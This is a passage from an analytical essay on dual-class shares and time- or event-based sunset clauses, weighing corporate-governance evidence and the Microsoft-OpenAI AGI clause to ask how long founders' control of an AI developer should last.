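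Controllers could end the arrangement by giving every share one vote, but only 124 of the 695 companies did so within nine years. Much of the reason is that a controller with a small stake gets little of the gain from giving up control. If doing so would add $200 million to the value of the $10 billion company, the founder with 5% would gain $10 million, and would refuse if being in charge was worth more than that to them.

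Kim and colleagues studied the same question by looking at companies that switched. Their main tests followed 186 single-class companies that adopted dual-class shares and 224 dual-class companies that went back to one class. For each group, they compared the change in q with the change over the same years at companies that had not switched. Adopting dual-class shares raised q by 0.21 in the year of the switch. The gain held for about five years and had essentially gone by the tenth. Abandoning the structure lowered q at first, and that effect faded too. When companies that had been public for 12 years or less announced a switch to dual-class shares, their share price rose by an average of 2.9%. At older companies the reaction was 3.5 points lower, which makes it slightly negative.

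Companies that adopted dual-class shares went on to produce patents that later inventors cited more, and the increase lasted after the gain in value had faded. Kim and colleagues argue that founders work harder on things that are useful only to their own company when nobody can dismiss them once the work is done. Their paper replaces Kim and Michaely's *Sticking around Too Long* (2019) and reverses its finding that dual-class companies became less innovative as they matured. People still cite the earlier paper for that finding.

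The new paper also found that when sales were weak, mature dual-class companies adjusted their investment to their opportunities less than comparable single-class companies did, possibly because the people in charge were reluctant to shrink what they had built. It found no such difference for young dual-class companies.

### High returns and low valuations

Ritter's figures seem to contradict this. They give the average return to an investor who bought at the end of the first day of trading and held for three years, or until the company left the market.

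| Offerings, 1980–2024 | Number | Three-year return | Compared with the whole market | Compared with similar listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |
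| All dual-class | 924 | 29.5% | −6.7 points | −1.9 points |
| All single-class | 8,329 | 18.0% | −22.0 points | −9.7 points |

The 18.6 figure that defenders of founder control favor covers only technology companies. Dual-class companies as a whole trailed similar listed companies by 1.9 points, while newly listed single-class companies trailed by 9.7. An average over 309 companies also depends heavily on a few big winners, because a share can lose at most 100% but can gain without limit. One company that returned 2,000% would raise the average by more than six points.

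High returns are compatible with a later discount for a few reasons. The simplest is that Ritter measures returns for only three years, while the discount that Cremers and colleagues found starts at about seven years.

Returns and valuations also measure different things. A return is the change in a share's price, plus any dividends, while q compares a company's market value with its assets at one moment. Suppose two companies list with $100 million of assets each. Investors value the dual-class one at $300 million (a q of 3) and the single-class one at $250 million (a q of 2.5). Both fund their growth from profits. Some years later, the dual-class company has $300 million of assets and a market value of $600 million (a q of 2), and the other has $200 million of assets and a market value of $450 million (a q of 2.25). The dual-class shareholders have made 100% and the others 80%, even though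 the dual-class company now has the lower q.

Buyers may also demand a lower price from the start. If they pay less because they expect a controller to waste some of their money, their later returns will be normal or better, even though the company is worth less than it would be under other rules. According to Adams and Ferreira's survey, Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter found that dual-class companies that went public in the 1990s sold at lower prices relative to their earnings from the first day and did no worse afterwards. In a later sample, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that holders of low-vote shares in family-controlled companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than investors in ordinary companies without a controlling family. They interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk of mistreatment. If they are right, a high return partly reflects investors' distrust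 of the controller and is poor evidence that the controller runs the company well.

### Do protected chief executives stay longer?

The usual fear about dual-class shares is entrenchment, meaning that a boss stays on regardless of results. Recent work gives this fear less support than one might expect. In 2025 Aran, Broughman and Pollman matched each of 79 dual-class companies that had gone public since 2002 with two single-class companies, according to Adams and Ferreira. The median chief executive stayed for 5.6 years after the offering at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others.

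Takeovers explained the gap in chief executive turnover. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and 16% of the dual-class ones, and chief executives normally leave when their companies are acquired. Excluding takeovers, chief executives left at nearly the same rate, 7.0% a year at dual-class companies and 7.6% at single-class ones. Poor performance led to departures about as often in both groups. In a broader sample with 466 dual-class companies, Adams and Ferreira also found no meaningful difference in tenure, and the boards of the two kinds of company were similar in size and share of outside directors.

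This is only partly reassuring, because a founder can hand over the chief executive's job, keep the votes and choose the successor. Cremers and colleagues tracked founders who held a top position when their company went public. Eight years later, 88% of those at dual-class companies still had a leadership role, even if only a board seat, compared with 76% at single-class companies.

Defenders of protected control want to stop a determined buyer from taking over a developer with a safety mission. Buyers acquired dual-class companies half as often as other companies, but they still acquired some, since a controller who likes the price can sell.

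### Companies choose their own structure

All of these comparisons are complicated by the fact that founders with a sought-after company and plenty of private money get dual-class shares, while others often don't. If such companies then trade at a premium, the shares may not be the cause. The later decline could be just as misleading, because a company that investors were very keen on in its first year will often look more ordinary by its eighth. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results fit this explanation. But they found that sales grew at almost the same rate at both kinds of company in the first three years (42% and 40% a year), and they note that over-enthusiasm alone would not explain why companies with a widening wedge fell furthest. However, the wedge may widen because founders sell when they see trouble coming.

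Gompers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of dual-class shares by looking for traits that make a company more likely to have them but do not otherwise affect its value. One such trait was having the founder's name in the company's name. Adams and Ferreira object that such a name usually means a founder or family is still involved, which itself affects value. The objection also applies to other studies. Anderson and colleagues found that a founding family held the high-vote shares at 89% of dual-class companies in a large sample from 2001 to 2017, so comparing dual-class with single-class companies largely means comparing family businesses with others.

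Kim and colleagues have the most serious answer so far. Before the switches, q at future adopters of dual-class shares moved in step with q at other companies, so it was not already rising faster. Their model also implies that if the pattern came merely from which founders choose dual-class shares, those founders would put in less effort, and the patents suggest that they put in more. That test assumes that founders differ in only one trait at a time. A further test relies on the New York Stock Exchange's requirement, until 1986, of one vote per share. Two other American exchanges allowed dual-class shares, and companies that switched on those exchanges gained about 0.28 of q over similar New York companies that could not. But only 22 companies made that switch, and their situation during the takeover battles of the 1980s had little in common with that of a founder listing an AI developer.

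Belgium came nearer to a real experiment. Dual-class companies made up half the value of its stock market in 1930. During that decade the exchange began marking their names with one asterisk if they had been dual-class from the start and two if they had switched later. In 1934 parliament abolished the structure. Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025), whose paper is also in Adams and Ferreira's survey, found that share prices of companies that had switched fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose at the abolition. Prices of companies that had been dual-class from the start hardly reacted to the asterisks and fell slightly at the abolition. This fits the American evidence that the timing of protection matters, but the law affected every company on the same day, so it is hard to rule out other causes for the price changes at the abolition.

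There is decent evidence that unequal votes bring an early benefit that wears off, but only weak evidence that they destroy value by themselves. Adams and Ferreira called this literature inconclusive in a 2008 review, and in 2026 they again found the evidence on company value inconclusive.

### What shareholder value leaves out

A better experiment would still leave the main question about AI developers open, because q and returns measure only what shareholders gain. On these measures, the polluting company in Hart and Zingales's example would score above the clean one, though it leaves society worse off. A developer that skipped its safety tests and suffered no consequences would also look well governed.

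A small stake also reduces what a controller personally loses by showing restraint. If the founder with 5% of the $10 billion company gives up $200 million of its profit to test a model properly, the founder bears $10 million of the cost, the same as for the vanity acquisition, and the company's market value might fall by as much. Kim and colleagues touch on this when they list altruistic founders among the cases in which dual-class shares do relatively little damage, but they do not test it.

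Some of these findings apply to companies with a mission more clearly than others. Higher pay for chief executives and a refusal to abandon bad acquisitions serve no public purpose that anyone has named, so the results of Masulis and colleagues should worry people who care about safety as much as people who care about dividends. The patent results are harder to interpret. A founder who is safe from dismissal may invent more, which at a company building advanced AI could mean better safety research or a faster race. The researchers sorted companies by votes, ownership, age and industry, but did not separate founders with a sincere mission from those without one.

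## Should control expire on a fixed date?

If unequal votes help a young company but the benefit fades as the company ages, an obvious remedy is to let founders have them for a limited time. A time-based sunset ends them on a date that buyers know before they invest.

On the expiry date, the high-vote shares become ordinary ones, and no shareholder meeting has to approve the change. The founders of the 100-share company, who hold 20 shares with ten votes each, drop from 71.4% of the votes to 20%. They keep their jobs and their stock, and they may still be the largest shareholders, but the other shareholders can now outvote them. A share with a fixed 50.1% of the votes and no economic rights has no ordinary equivalent to convert into, so a sunset would have to cancel its votes.

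### Who votes on a renewal

Some charters make the date final, and others let shareholders extend it. How useful an extension vote is to investors depends on who may vote. Suppose the founders of the 100-share company want another seven years of control, which requires a majority of all existing votes.

| Voting rule | Public shares the founders must win over |
|---|---|
| Ten votes for each founder share, one for each public share | None, since the founders already have 200 of the 280 votes |
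| All shares vote together, one vote each | 31 of 80 |
| Public shares vote separately, one vote each | 41 of 80 |

Under the first rule, the expiry date has no effect. Under the second, the founders need the votes of 39% of the public shares. Only the third gives public shareholders a real veto.

In October 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other large investors, petitioned the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to list new dual-class companies only if their unequal votes ended within seven years. According to *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019), the Council would have allowed extensions of up to seven years each if a majority of the outstanding shares in every class agreed. A Canadian investors' coalition would also let holders of low-vote shares extend the unequal votes, but for no more than five extra years.

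Requiring a majority of outstanding public shares makes renewal harder, because an investor who doesn't vote counts as a no. If the holders of only 60 of the 80 public shares vote, the founders still need 41 of those 60 votes, or 68%.

### The case for a date

The main argument for a fixed date comes from Bebchuk and Kastiel's 2017 article on how dual-class shares get worse with age. Controllers with small stakes seldom give up control voluntarily, so the end date has to be set in advance, while the founders still want something from investors.

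An expiry date is also hard to dispute, whereas it may take a doctor or a judge to establish that a controlling shareholder is no longer capable. Sumner Redstone controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS into his nineties, when he reportedly could no longer speak coherently, and his daughter fought both boards over the use of his votes.

Robert Jackson, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, supported the idea with data in February 2018. He accepted that dual-class shares can help innovative companies create long-term value, according to Olshan's *SEC Commissioner Lends Historical Perspective to Perpetual Dual-Class Stock Debate*. But he objected to perpetual control, which founders could pass to their children and which he called "corporate royalty".

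Jackson's staff looked at 157 companies that had gone public with dual-class shares over about 15 years, 71 with a sunset and 86 without (Nelson, 2018, *SEC’s Jackson questions rationale for dual-class ‘forever shares’*). The two groups had similar valuations for the first two years after listing, but by the seventh year the companies with sunsets were worth more relative to their assets. Jackson compared dual-class companies with each other because single-class companies might differ from them in ways he could not control for. He cautioned that his results did not show that the share structure caused the lower valuations.

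There are good reasons to give these numbers little weight. Sharfman (2018), in *SEC Commissioner Robert Jackson and Perpetual Dual Class Shares*, objected that the staff had used a crude version of Tobin's q and that companies listed since 2013 dominated the sample. None of those companies had been listed for seven years when Jackson spoke, so the seven-year gap must come from the minority of the 157 that had listed by early 2011.

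Sharfman also objects that Jackson's staff counted Google among the companies with a sunset, although its founders' extra votes were due to end only when they died. This objection matters more for the choice of a date, because a group that mixes dated sunsets with ones like Google's cannot show that dates work. It is also unclear why a sunset many years away would change a company's value soon after listing, unless the founders who accept sunsets differ from those who refuse them.

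The larger study by Cremers and colleagues is better evidence that the advantage of dual-class shares fades. But it compared dual-class companies with single-class ones, so it does not show that companies do better when their charters set an end date.

Sharfman also thought that "perpetual" control rarely lasts, because founders sell the company, give up their extra votes when they gain enough by doing so, or go bankrupt. He guessed that only about ten companies had listed with perpetual structures in 2015. But the law firm Cooley (2025) followed a group of companies after they went public and found that 88% of those still active had kept their multi-class shares. Offerings with unequal votes are also far more common than in 2015.

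### What investors and exchanges ask for

The Council prefers one vote per share everywhere but accepts a sunset of seven years or less, according to ISS-Corporate's *Dual Class Share Structures*. By 2023 the two leading proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, which recommend how funds should vote, were using the same limit. The American exchanges did not make this limit a listing rule. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019), a letter to Nasdaq, called a mandatory expiry date extremely unwise. Nasdaq has since listed Anthropic, whose co-founders' share lapses when an event occurs rather than on a fixed date.

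In 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority let companies with dual-class shares into the top tier of the London market on condition that the extra votes expired after five years. In 2024 it dropped the time limit for founders and other individuals but set a ten-year limit for funds and companies that had invested before the listing.

Hong Kong and Singapore began allowing dual-class listings in 2018, after the Chinese company Alibaba had listed in New York so that it could use a form of dual-class control. In both places, the extra votes end on events such as a founder's death or departure from the board, not on a fixed date. Under India's 2019 rules, founders' extra votes end five years after listing, though the other shareholders can extend them once, for up to five more years.

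Companies have moved partway towards what investors want. Only two of the 139 dual-class companies in Winden's survey had a dated sunset before 2010, but 32% of those that listed from 2010 onwards had one. *Dual Class* (2025) cites a count by the research firm Minerva Analytics in which almost four-fifths of 259 American dual-class companies had some kind of sunset, though usually not the kind investors prefer. Most of the 33 newly listed companies with several share classes in MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* had no clause to restore equal votes over time.

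### Any date is a guess

Fisch and Solomon object to ending founders' control on a fixed date because the date doesn't depend on whether a founder still has good ideas. Some founders run out in three years and others keep going for twenty, and nobody can tell which kind a founder is when the company lists. They take no side on whether dual-class shares are good for investors.

The time limits companies choose support this. EVO Payments picked three years, Groupon five, Yelp seven, Fitbit twelve and Zoom fifteen. Workday picked twenty when it listed in 2012, with founders aged 71 and 46 who would be 91 and 66 when the limit expired. Fisch and Solomon found no sign that companies base the length on the founder or on how much time the business needs, although that time can vary a lot. By one estimate, bringing a cancer drug to market takes six to fifteen years.

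A controller may also behave differently as a known expiry date approaches. Fisch and Solomon call such a date a "sharp cliff," a phrase they borrow from the law professor Jack Coffee. A founder who is about to lose control has a reason to use it first, perhaps by selling the controlling stake at a premium or steering a promising project to another company they own. They might also put less effort into a business that others will soon run. The prediction is reasonable, but few companies had reached their dates when Fisch and Solomon made it, and they offered no case of a founder doing these things because a deadline was near.

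A renewal vote is the usual answer to both problems, since it lets shareholders keep a founder who is doing well. Fisch and Solomon expect shareholders to vote badly, because control is worth money and voting against renewal transfers it to them.

Suppose the public owns 90% of a $10 billion company. The founder's control makes the company $300 million more valuable, and the public's share of that is $270 million. A buyer would pay a $400 million premium for control. That premium belongs to the founder while the founder has control, but if control expires it is spread over all the shares, so the public gets $360 million. Public shareholders therefore gain $90 million by ending the founder's control, even though the company loses $300 million in value. In this simple case they renew only if the founder adds more value than a buyer would pay for control.

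A renewal vote takes the decision away from founders with small stakes, who tend to keep control too long, and gives it to voters who may end it too early.

I find Fisch and Solomon's second objection weaker on its face but harder to dismiss for a technology company. If investors could not judge the founder's plan on the day of the offering, they may be no better at judging the next plan seven years later. Investors can learn something about the person in charge from seven years of accounts, as Fisch and Solomon concede, but much less about a technology that does not exist yet.

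### What happened when the dates arrived

By 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors had recorded only three companies whose unequal votes ended on a set date: Groupon, MaxLinear and Texas Roadhouse. Some analysts had expected buyers to appear once founders lost their veto, but none had by the time Fisch and Solomon wrote. EVO Payments passed its three-year date in 2021, and the larger payments company Global Payments bought it in 2023. Google bought Fitbit in January 2021, about six years before its founders' extra votes would have ended.

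Twilio, which sells messaging software to businesses, shows how much an expiry date can affect a company. It listed in 2016 with a seven-year sunset, and its high-vote shares became ordinary ones in June 2023. Activist funds were soon pressing for changes to the board and the sale of part of the business. Jeff Lawson, the co-founder and chief executive, stepped down in January 2024. Investors who thought Lawson was managing the company badly would call that a success, but a founder with a safety mission would see it as the outcome that protected control was supposed to prevent.

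In December 2020, shareholders of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, voted to prolong its dual-class structure and set a final date for it. The package they approved also included other governance improvements, according to The Trade Desk (2020). The company's share price had roughly tripled that year.

A pension fund sued over the extension, which a Delaware court upheld in 2022. Under the test the court used, judges defer to the decision if an independent committee with the power to refuse negotiated the change and an informed majority of the shareholders other than the controller freely approved it. Otherwise the controller may have to prove that the terms were fair, and Berger, Fisch and Solomon (2023), in *Extending Dual Class Stock*, doubt that a court could put a value on a few more years of control. Berger's law firm had represented The Trade Desk's founder.

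In 2025 The Trade Desk proposed extending its control structure by ten years, to December 22, 2035 (Quartr, *The Trade Desk (TTD) Proxy Filing summary*, 2025). The board argued that the structure preserved long-term leadership under the current chief executive and pointed to strong growth and shareholder returns. *Double Trouble* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that the board put the extension in the same resolution as a waiver of jury trials, so shareholders could not accept one and reject the other.

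Shareholders met on September 16, 2025. In May 2026, after the original expiration date, The Trade Desk (2026) still referred to its ordinary stock as Class A. This is consistent with an extension but doesn't prove one, since a company can keep the label after its other class of stock is gone. The argument from past returns has weakened, because a page Boardroom Alpha published after the meeting showed a one-year loss of 72.9% for shareholders.

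The 2020 vote is evidence against the claim that investors will never renew. Berger and colleagues still expect most institutions to refuse, because many have blanket policies against unequal voting rights. They also think that uncertainty about extensions leads founders to ask for longer initial sunsets than they need. They propose writing the terms of any extension into the charter before listing, including who must approve it and what the company must have achieved.

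### Seven, ten and twenty years in AI

Sunsets of seven, ten and twenty years, counted from Anthropic's listing in November 2026, would end in 2033, 2036 and 2046. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the arrival of very powerful AI as a hazardous passage for humanity in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. If protected control exists to get a developer through that passage, the right length depends on when it starts and how long it lasts. A sunset in year *S* is long enough when

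*S* ≥ *T* + *D*

where *T* is the year the danger begins and *D* is the number of years it lasts. Anything left over is time in which the same people hold control after the reason for it has gone.

Forecasts of *T* differ by more than a decade. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). These are different milestones, so both forecasts could be right, and the danger might last from the first to the second.

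The table compares three possible dangerous periods. The five-year length in the first two is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.

| Sunset | Danger from 2028 to 2033 | Danger from 2040 to 2045 | Danger from 2028 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 (7 years) | Ends with the danger | Ends 7 years before it starts | Ends 7 years too soon |
| 2036 (10 years) | 3 years left over | Ends 4 years before it starts | Ends 4 years too soon |
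| 2046 (20 years) | 13 years left over | 1 year left over | 6 years left over |

The seven-year norm suits a developer only if the danger comes early and passes quickly. A ten-year term adds a little margin in that case but is still too short for the other two. A twenty-year term covers all three, but in the first case control would last 13 years longer than needed. Amodei, who is 43, would be 63 when it expired.

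Even a twenty-year term could expire too early. If the danger begins with full automation and lasts five years, a 2046 sunset is late enough only if full automation arrives by 2041. With a median forecast of 2040, the chance of that is only slightly better than even. The assumed length of the danger matters just as much if it begins early. A danger that began in 2028 and lasted ten years would continue for two years after a 2036 sunset.

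Investors chose the seven-year limit with ordinary companies in mind. Seven years before Anthropic listed, it did not exist and OpenAI had not released GPT-3, the model that showed many people what large language models could do. Setting a 2033 expiry date now means guessing what will suit an industry that may change at least as much again.

A fixed expiry date also creates more dangerous incentives at an AI developer. A founder about to lose control of an advertising company might sell it on good terms, but one about to lose control of a company with extremely capable models might rush out a release or sell to a buyer with worse safety practices. If the date falls during the dangerous period, the founder will face these temptations when mistakes would harm outsiders the most.

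A short sunset with a renewal vote would avoid fixing the whole period in advance, but the voters would be the same investors the mission was supposed to be protected from. They would vote in 2033 with the share price in mind, perhaps just when safety work had become most expensive. Berger and colleagues' idea of writing the conditions into the charter would handle this problem better than a vote alone, and they mention AI companies that do not want to sell control of their technology to the highest bidder. A charter could, for example, make renewal depend on the developer's safety record, if it also named someone independent to judge that record.

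Founders have to accept an expiry date before they list, when investors can still refuse to buy. That moment has passed at Anthropic, and adding a date to the co-founders' share would now need their consent.

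## Should control expire on an event?

Setting a date for a founder's control to expire means guessing when that control will stop being useful. Fisch and Solomon prefer an event-based sunset because it ends control when something removes the reason for it, such as the founder's death. Event-based limits go back to at least 1976, when the American Stock Exchange let Wang Laboratories, a computer maker, list with unequal votes on several conditions, including that the high-vote shares would lose some of their privileges if they fell below a set fraction of the company.

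### How common the triggers are

For *Sunrise, Sunset*, Winden (2018) read the charters of 139 dual-class companies and recorded what would end the extra votes. Many charters had more than one trigger.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Listed before 2000 (44 companies) | Listed from 2000 to 2017 (95 companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The high-vote shares, or the founder's stake, become too small a part of the company | 8 | 40 |
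| Divestment | Holders give up too many of their high-vote shares | 8 | 11 |
| Transfer | A holder passes the shares to someone the charter doesn't allow | 14 | 77 |
| Death or incapacity | A holder or founder dies or becomes legally incapable | 2 | 46 |
| Separation | The founder stops working for the company | 0 | 3 |

These counts make the charters look stricter than they are. Winden judged that 74 of the 139 companies had no effective sunset, either because they had none or because exceptions and very low thresholds made theirs ineffective. The share was 80% for companies listed before 2000 and 40% for later ones. But the sample leaves out most companies that have since been sold or closed, so it may miss some triggers that worked.

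Dilution triggers are more common in newer counts. *Dual Class* reports Minerva's 2025 figures, in which 120 of 259 American companies (46%) had them, compared with 35% in Winden's survey. Trends in separation triggers are harder to track. Winden found only three companies with them, but ISS-Corporate reported in 2022 that most of the sunset clauses it examined depended on the founder leaving a management or board post. Two of Winden's three companies had listed in 2017, so the practice was probably growing, but such a large increase suggests that the two counts also classified clauses differently.

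In *The Contractual Limits of Control*, Petrucci (2025) studies 325 charters and objects to counting clauses one at a time, because the limits in a charter work together. A weak dilution trigger matters less if the founder can't pass the shares to anyone. Petrucci concludes that worries about unequal voting rights may be overstated. But clauses can also weaken each other, since one generous exception for family trusts may defeat both a transfer rule and a death rule.

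### A stake that shrinks

Controllers with small stakes bear little of the loss from their bad decisions, so it makes sense to end their control when their stake gets too small. Of the 48 dilution triggers in Winden's survey, 54% took effect when the high-vote shares fell below 10% of all shares. But with ten votes each, those shares lose their majority at 9.1% anyway, so the trigger ends control only slightly earlier than dilution alone would.

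Whether a threshold has any effect depends on how many votes each high-vote share carries. Cooley's *Considerations for implementing a multi class share structure* (2025) gives a typical range of ten to twenty, with fifty in rare cases. The table shows the percentage of votes the high-vote class still holds at each threshold.

| Threshold, as a share of the company | 10 votes each | 20 votes each | 50 votes each |
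|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5% | 51.3% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| 25% | 76.9% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

A 5% trigger on ten-vote shares does not limit majority control, because the holders will have lost their majority long before it takes effect. A 25% trigger takes effect while the holders still have a large majority of the votes, at any of these ratios. Low thresholds are sometimes reached. Yelp's two classes of stock became one in 2016, when its high-vote shares fell below 10%.

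Winden thinks the expiry of founders' control should depend on how many shares they sell, not on how many new shares the company issues. A founder who sells is less committed to the plan, while a founder whose percentage falls because the company raised money may be as committed as ever, and might refuse useful capital to stay above the ownership threshold. This matters a good deal for a frontier AI developer, which may have to sell shares repeatedly to pay for computing power. If dilution could end their control, its founders might have to choose between keeping control and raising that money.

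Divestment triggers vary widely, however. Ford's was equal to 47.5% of the high-vote shares then outstanding, while Forest City Enterprises, a property company, had one below 1%. Snap's founders lose their extra votes if they keep less than 30% of the high-vote shares they held at the listing. Sales of their other shares don't count, which helps explain how they could cut their economic stakes so far and stay in charge.

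### Heirs and trusts

Investors who accept a founder's control are betting on that person, and a transfer rule stops the founder from passing control to someone else. Of the 44 companies with high-vote shares that listed before 2000, 30 let holders transfer those shares to anyone. Google's charter changed common practice in 2004 by barring its founders from giving their high-vote shares to relatives. The founders could put the shares in a trust only if they kept the sole power to vote and sell them. Of the 84 companies that listed later, 14 allowed free transfer.

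Facebook loosened the rule again in 2012. Its charter allowed transfers to relatives and charities, let the recipients keep the extra votes after the giver died, and dropped Google's condition for trusts. Winden found that both models spread through law firms. Clients of Wilson Sonsini, which had advised Google, mostly followed Google's terms, and several clients of Fenwick & West, which had advised Facebook, followed Facebook's. The firm that drafts a company's charter may therefore partly determine whether a founder's children can inherit control.

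A death trigger has the same purpose, since a dead founder can't carry out a plan. In most charters it converts only the shares of the person who died, and just eight companies in the survey ended the whole structure on the founder's death. The drafting also leaves ways out:

- Castlight Health, a health-software company, exempted shares that the holder had given away before dying.
- Zynga, a games company, applied its rule to shares that ordinary holders had moved to relatives or trusts, but not to those its founder, Mark Pincus, had moved.
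- Inovalon, a health-data company, covered only shares acquired after it went public, which left out the founder's.

Incapacity is a more awkward trigger, as the dispute over Sumner Redstone's votes showed. Charters typically rely on a legal finding of incapacity, and the founder's votes still count while the family contests it in court.

### Leaving which job?

Control granted so that a founder can run the company has little purpose once the founder stops running it. But a founder who steps down as chief executive can keep another leadership role. Dual-class founders typically stop being chief executive within six years of listing. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) gives the example of Logan Green, who stepped down as chief executive of the ride-hailing company Lyft four years after it listed and became chair of the board. Most founders in the study by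 Cremers and colleagues still had some leadership role after eight years.

These figures come from different samples, but together they show how much the length of control depends on how the trigger is defined. A trigger tied to the chief executive's job would often end control within six years. One that required the founder to give up every post would rarely take effect in the first eight. CarGurus, a car-sales website, and Hamilton Lane, an investment manager, chose the second type in 2017, with the added condition that the founder leaves voluntarily. Anthropic's co-founders' share has a variant based on how many of them remain.

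Facebook's 2016 plan would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes if he resigned or if the company dismissed him for cause. "Cause" required deliberate acts, in bad faith, that did the company material and demonstrable harm. The directors who would have had to find cause owed their seats to his votes. Facebook later dropped the plan, so investors never got these new limits on his control.

The investment bank Moelis & Company has a stricter rule. Its founder, Kenneth Moelis, keeps ten votes a share only while he honors a promise to give the firm most of his working time, and he loses them if a court convicts him of certain felonies. No other charter in the survey had a felony trigger. It is an interesting model for a safety trigger because a jury with no ties to the company decides whether the event has happened.

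Even then, votes may not be the founder's only source of control. Shobe and Shobe found that over a quarter of dual-class companies that listed from 2000 to 2021 also gave insiders significant control rights by contract. Moelis was one of them. A sunset that turns high-vote shares into ordinary ones leaves those contract rights in place unless the contract has its own sunset.

### Whether the triggers help

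Aran and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kim and colleagues that triggers based on ownership or transfer rarely return a dual-class company to a single class of shares.

They might still change how founders behave. *Riding off into the Sunset*, a study of recent American offerings, found that companies with sunsets outperformed both single-class companies and dual-class ones without sunsets, especially when the trigger was the founder's death, incapacity or departure. To separate the effect of sunsets from the kind of company that chooses them, the researchers used the fact that some Silicon Valley law firms recommend sunsets more than others. Winden's evidence about templates supports that approach, although the best law firms may also attract the best companies.

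The study also found evidence against sunsets. They made executives less willing to take risks, and the quality of innovation fell. A shareholder in a software company would see that as a drawback. Less risk-taking might be welcome at an AI developer, but the study didn't measure safety, and a risk-averse company could cut safety research as easily as anything else.

Kim and colleagues also suspect that founders work less hard when they expect a sunset to end their control. When companies went back to one class of shares, value initially fell at those without a sunset but hardly changed at those with one, whether dated or triggered by a transfer. The researchers think companies with a sunset had less value to lose because their founders had worked less hard all along. Investors may instead have seen the change coming and already adjusted the price.

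### The clause about AGI

None of these triggers involves AI. The closest precedent for one that does comes from a commercial contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to change once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when that had happened.

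OpenAI therefore judged whether it had reached AGI, and declaring that it had could free it from obligations to Microsoft. The companies amended this in October 2025. Under the new terms, which Willison quotes in a history of the clause's wording, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and remain the only host of the service through which other developers use OpenAI's models. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

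According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the two companies would also share revenue until the panel verified AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before AGI was declared, it would have to stay within limits on computing power.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that it said would bring "greater predictability". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the amendment removed the AGI clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive license through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030.

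Microsoft and OpenAI, which both had large legal budgets and strong reasons to get the wording right, replaced AGI with dates in their agreement. They changed much else in the same negotiation, including OpenAI's freedom to sell through other cloud providers, so the vagueness of "AGI" may not have been the main reason, though nobody could have planned a budget around such a vague event.

### What a trigger tied to AI needs

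A usable trigger for ending control has to be an event that outsiders can observe. A share register shows when a stake falls below 10%, and a death certificate settles most arguments about whether someone has died. AGI has no equivalent record, and well-informed people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies.

An event-based sunset also needs a judge with no stake in whether the event has occurred. The expert panel was an improvement, but under the published terms it only checked declarations that OpenAI chose to make. That guards against a company declaring AGI too early. Founders who would lose control when their company reached AGI would instead be tempted never to declare it, leaving the panel nothing to review. The judge must therefore be able to start a review without the controllers' permission.

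The clause was strongest on what should happen after the event. It stated an outcome for each right, and it set a final date for the research rights in case the event never happened or nobody agreed that it had.

Founders' control should not end as soon as AI reaches a set capability level, because investors would then take over just as the technology became most dangerous. It would work better to end control, say, ten years after a named outside body confirmed that level. Unlike a fixed date, this doesn't depend on a guess about when the danger begins. However, the developer could still delay the start of the ten years by keeping its strongest model away from the testers.

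A failed safety audit is easier to observe, but companies usually choose and pay their auditors. A developer could avoid triggering a clause tied to breaches of its own safety policy by rewriting the policy first. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 would not have triggered such a clause.

Winden suggests two triggers that are close to a safety test. The first would end control if revenue, income or the share price stayed below its level at the listing for two or three years. Winden warns that managers would manipulate these figures. A developer could manipulate safety test scores in much the same way. The second would end or limit control if a court found that the founder had breached a duty to shareholders. A court is about as independent as any judge could be, but a developer can endanger the public without breaching any duty to its shareholders.

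### Testing a clause

Suppose a developer's charter contained the following invented clause:

> If the review panel finds that the company has released a model without completing every test in the safety schedule attached to this charter, the founders' special share loses its votes 90 days later. The independent trust then casts those votes for five years, after which they lapse. An arbitration body appoints the panel, which may open an inquiry at any time.

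The trigger is fairly easy to observe, since a release has a date and a test leaves records. But "released" wouldn't cover a model that the company uses only internally, perhaps to help build its successor. A company could also "complete" a test by failing it or running it badly. And the schedule would quickly become outdated, because tests written in 2026 may reveal little about the models of 2031. Adding "or uses internally" would close the first gap. The other two require regular updates to the schedule, which someone other than the founders should make.

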